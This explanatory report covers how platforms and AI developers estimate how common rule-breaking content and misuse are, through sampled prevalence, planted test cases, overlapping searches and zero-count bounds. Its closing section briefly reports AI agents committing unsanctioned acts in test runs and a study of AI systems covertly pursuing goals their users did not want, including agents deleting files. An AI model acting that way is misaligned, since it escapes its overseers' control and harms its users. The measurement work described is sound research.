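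Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) describes how Meta draws a sample of views on Facebook or Instagram and has at least two people check each sampled item against the rules, with a third to settle disagreements. Prevalence is the estimated number of views of rule-breaking content divided by the estimated total number of views. Both companies sample views rather than posts because a post that a million people see can do more harm than one that nobody opens. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Unlike a count of removals, the sample can also include posts that nobody had detected or reported.

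Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the latest Meta figures, and Google (2025) puts YouTube's rate at around 0.1 per cent:

| Share of views that break the rules | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, all rules except spam | 0.18% (early 2021) | about 0.1% (2025) |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (late 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (mid-2026) |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (late 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (mid-2026) |
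| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (late 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (mid-2026) |

Meta attributes the rise in violent content to events in the world. Readers can't use the table to rank the companies, because each writes its own rules and Meta publishes a separate figure for each type of content.

### When a company removes more

Suppose that rule-breaking posts would get two million of a platform's billion views if nobody removed them. The company removes enough of them early to prevent half of those views, so prevalence is about 0.1 per cent. If it then works harder and prevents three-quarters, removals rise by about half and prevalence falls to about 0.05 per cent.

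The number of hateful posts Facebook found doubled between the first and second quarters of 2020, and the number on Instagram rose from 808,000 to 3.3 million. The company attributed the rise largely to better automated detection, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*. A year later, Rosen (2021) reported in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that hate speech had fallen over three quarters to about 0.05 per cent of views.

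In early 2025, Meta relaxed its rules and its enforcement. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals fell by as much as half in some categories. The counts alone could have suggested that abuse had halved, but Meta said prevalence was largely unchanged for most problems. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that violent content and bullying did increase on Facebook. But looser rules also lower measured prevalence, because posts that Meta now allows no longer count as violations.

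Prevalence measures the abuse people see after the company has removed what it caught. A low figure can mean that few people post abuse or that the company quickly removes a lot of it. An AI developer that published a sampled rate would therefore have to say whether it sampled users' requests, which would measure attempted misuse, or the model's answers, which would measure what got past its refusals.

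### The company labels its own sample

Facebook agreed to publish its hate speech rate and undergo an independent audit after civil rights groups organised an advertising boycott in 2020, according to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook offers up first ever estimate of hate speech prevalence* (2020). The accountants Ernst & Young examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly. Their opinion did not cover Meta's rules, whether its reviewers had labelled content correctly, or the appendix in which Meta explains its sampling. An outside advisory group had earlier looked at the sampling and labelling methods, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019).

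Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to review YouTube's method for estimating its violative view rate. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", but he did not assess the quality of the reviewers' decisions or see the underlying data. His conclusion gives the rate as 0.01 per cent, but his table gives it as 0.18 per cent.

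The labels deserve more scrutiny than the arithmetic, because a measured rate can change when reviewers or rules change. Late in 2025, Instagram's rate for adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* largely explains several other increases in the same way. YouTube says its own rate rose slightly when it tightened its rules on gambling.

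Small labelling errors matter because violations are rare. If each reviewer wrongly marks 1 per cent of harmless posts as violations, and their mistakes are independent, two reviewers and a tiebreaker will together mislabel about 0.03 per cent of them. A true rate of 0.08 per cent would then be measured as 0.11 per cent. Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. It credits the 2026 fall in nudity on Facebook to AI models that closed gaps in enforcement, but the new way of measuring may have contributed.

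### Harm that an average hides

An overall rate can stay flat while a small group receives much more abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, found that threats and abuse aimed at US lawmakers on Meta's platforms jumped after Meta's 2025 moderation changes. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025, The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports.

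Both can be right, because people produce hundreds of billions of posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. An extra 23,000 comments among 100 billion is about 0.00002 per cent. That is far too little to change a figure that Meta publishes to the nearest 0.01 per cent, unless people saw those comments far more often than ordinary ones. To detect the change, Meta would have to sample what lawmakers receive and publish that rate separately.

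A rate per view also looks much smaller than a rate per person. In a complaint, 33 US states contrast Meta's figure of 10 or 11 views of hate speech per 10,000 views with an internal survey in which 19.3 per cent of Instagram users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination (Social Media Today). But at 10.5 views per 10,000, a user who looks at about 200 posts has a 19 per cent chance of seeing hate speech at least once, if it is evenly spread. The gap alone is therefore not evidence that Meta's figure is false.

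Meta has a case against the surveys too, because respondents apply their own definitions rather than the ones Meta's reviewers use. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition. But reviewers miss things that victims understand. Meta's bullying rate covers only cases that reviewers can recognise without deeper context, according to the bullying page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, so it leaves out a cruel joke that only classmates would understand.

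Readers need both the rate and the total. The NZ Herald reported that YouTube declined to publish the total number of views when it introduced its rate. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean ten million views if the total were ten billion. TikTok gave a total without a rate when it disclosed that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out certain words or hashtags. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) points out that nobody can judge from this number whether the filters work.

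Companies often have the denominator missing from their published figures. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) found that Snap's EU risk assessment did not disclose how many teenagers were enrolled in its parental controls. Plaintiffs in an American lawsuit put the share of teenagers enrolled at less than 0.33 per cent.

### Planting cases to see how many are caught

A developer can measure its detection rate directly by planting misuse and seeing how much of it the monitoring catches. Suppose testers use ordinary-looking accounts to send 400 prohibited requests, and the monitoring catches 120. The detection rate is 30 per cent, or roughly 25 to 35 per cent once chance is taken into account. If the developer confirmed 900 real cases over the same period, the estimated true incidence is

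**900 / 0.30 = 3,000,**

with a range of about 2,600 to 3,600.

The result depends on where the testers plant the requests. If they use only the consumer app, they measure sensitivity there but not coverage elsewhere. Suppose the developer detects 30 per cent of misuse in the app, but half of all misuse takes place in business traffic that it never examines. The overall detection rate is then 15 per cent, and 900 confirmed cases imply 6,000 in total.

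Planted cases are also probably easier to catch than real ones. A tester may ask for malware in a single message, while a criminal spreads the work over several accounts and presents it as routine maintenance. If real cases are half as easy to catch, the estimate again doubles to 6,000, so it is safer to treat 3,000 as a minimum. Testers can narrow the gap by copying cases that the developer missed and learned about from police or victims, since copies of cases it caught would mostly repeat the easy ones.

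Staff who review flags shouldn't know which cases are planted, or they may take more care than usual. Some misuse is illegal to plant, such as making or sending abuse images. A developer can instead add the hash of a harmless picture to its list of known abuse images and then upload the picture. This tests whether matching and reporting work, but not whether the classifier recognises new abuse images.

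### Comparing two searches

Two independent searches can provide an estimate without any planted cases. Suppose a developer finds 500 scam operations that use its model, and outside investigators find 200, of which 50 are also on the developer's list. The developer found a quarter of the outsiders' cases. If it also found a quarter of all the others, the total is

**500 × 200 / 50 = 2,000.**

Together, the two searches found 650 operations, so about 1,350 remain unknown. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. With an overlap of only 50, chance alone gives the estimate a margin of error of about 440 in either direction.

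A more serious error arises if both searches find the easy cases. Suppose there are really 5,000 operations:

| | Easy to find | Hard to find | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Developer finds | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Outsiders find | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Both find, on average | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The searches are independent within each group and produce the same 500, 200 and 50 as before, so the formula again gives 2,000, which is 40 per cent of the true figure. Most of the overlap consists of easy operations, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are.

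The formula can also give too high a total. If the developer searches for scams in English and the outsiders search for scams in Chinese, the two lists will have few cases in common. The two sides also need enough detail to recognise the same operation on both lists. The estimate is most credible when the second list comes from a source that works quite differently from the developer's classifiers, such as computers that police have seized from scammers.

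### What a zero can rule out

A random sample with no misuse in it puts a limit on how common misuse can be. If a share *p* of conversations is misuse, the chance that *n* random conversations contain none is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so with 95 per cent confidence the true rate is below

**3 / n.**

A developer that finds no misuse in 3,000 random conversations can say that misuse makes up less than about one conversation in 1,000. If it finds none in 300,000, the limit falls to about one in 100,000. If its reviewers recognise only half of the misuse they read, both limits double. A developer that reports no misuse has not established any limit if it does not say how many conversations it read or if it did not pick them at random.

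These limits are still far too loose for the worst misuse. Imagine a service with a billion conversations a week, of which 100 involve planning a mass attack. A random sample of 100,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. If it includes none, the developer can say only that there were fewer than about 30,000 such conversations that week. Meta has the same problem with terrorist propaganda on Facebook, and could say only that its prevalence was "at most" 0.05 per cent in late 2021. It published no prevalence figure for child sexual exploitation, although it acted on 19.8 million pieces of such content on Facebook that quarter.

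Sampling more heavily where the risk is high makes better use of reviewers' time. YouTube divides videos into groups by a classifier's risk score, takes a random sample from each group, and weights the results by each group's share of all views so that the extra sampling doesn't inflate the rate. In Barnett's illustration, the riskiest 1 per cent of views gets 6.4 per cent of a daily sample of 4,000, and the safest 80 per cent gets about half. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need to be about 1.7 times as large to be as precise.

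The gain can be much greater for rare misuse. Suppose a classifier gives its highest scores to a million of the billion conversations, and 80 of the 100 attack plans are among them. Reviewers who read 50,000 of the million will find four plans on average, enough for a rough estimate of 80. But the other 20 plans are among the 999 million conversations with lower scores. If reviewers read 50,000 of those and find nothing, there could still be up to about 60,000 plans there. Risk-based sampling therefore works well for misuse that the classifier scores highly, but it does little to narrow the estimate of how many plans the classifier misses.

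### Sampling private conversations

Most social media posts are public, so outsiders can sometimes draw their own samples. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for doing this on YouTube and TikTok. Chatbot conversations are private, so only the developer can sample them.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is affordable, because a developer needs to analyse only a small sample to estimate how often each harm occurs. Software could flag possibly harmful conversations for people to judge. This would save a lot of work, but the estimate would omit any misuse the software missed, so reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag.

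Reading randomly sampled conversations is intrusive. If one conversation in 1,000 is misuse, reviewers will read about 999 harmless ones for each case they find, and some will be about users' illnesses or marriages. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, reduces the intrusion by having Claude summarise conversations without identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups that include enough different users. This minimum protects privacy, but it also prevents analysts from seeing a method of attack that only two people have tried.

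Some business customers pay for contracts under which the developer does not keep their prompts, so those prompts can't be sampled later. If these customers account for 30 per cent of conversations and misuse makes up 0.1 per cent of the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.07 per cent to just over 30 per cent. The upper end is absurd, but the sample alone can't rule it out. Where the contract allows, software could label a random share of prompts as they arrive and keep only the totals. Planted tests are easier to arrange because testers can send their own requests through such an account without anyone reading a customer's data.

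### Rates for AI so far

Developers have studied ordinary use of their models much more openly than misuse. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages from more than a million conversations by purpose, such as writing or practical advice, so no researcher had to read them. If a similar study found no cases of a type of misuse in a random sample of a million conversations, that type would probably occur in at most about three conversations per million, provided the classifiers were reliable. The sample would have to include banned accounts, or it would miss many of the people who misuse the models.

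OpenAI came closer to publishing a rate of harm in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. These figures concern people in distress, not misuse, but a developer could publish the same two rates for fraud or requests for malware.

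Sampling could also settle some questions about counts that developers already publish. Based on appeals, Anthropic could have made 42,000 or 1.2 million mistakes among its 11.4 million bans in early 2026. If auditors reviewed 1,000 of those bans at random and found 50 mistakes, they would estimate 570,000 mistaken bans in total, with a range of about 420,000 to 720,000. Meta already publishes a comparable figure for the posts it removes. In mid-2026 it estimated that around 91 per cent of its removals on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram were correct, so roughly one removal in 12 was a mistake.

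Outsiders have so far measured the behaviour of AI systems more than misuse by people. The UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 report, which Lemieux and Abouzeid cite, at least gives a denominator for AI agents, which committed unsanctioned acts in 10 of 122 test runs.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,420 transcripts posted on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026 for AI systems that covertly pursued goals their users didn't want. They found 698 incidents. The ratio of incidents to transcripts, 0.4 per cent, doesn't measure how common this behaviour is, because the researchers selected posts by keyword and people are more likely to share a chatbot's strange behaviour than its ordinary answers.

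The trend is more informative. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing the subject rose 1.7-fold. Growing interest therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase, although wider use of AI agents might explain much of the rest. The method would work less well for human misuse, because fraudsters, unlike users whose AI agent has deleted their files, have no reason to post their transcripts.
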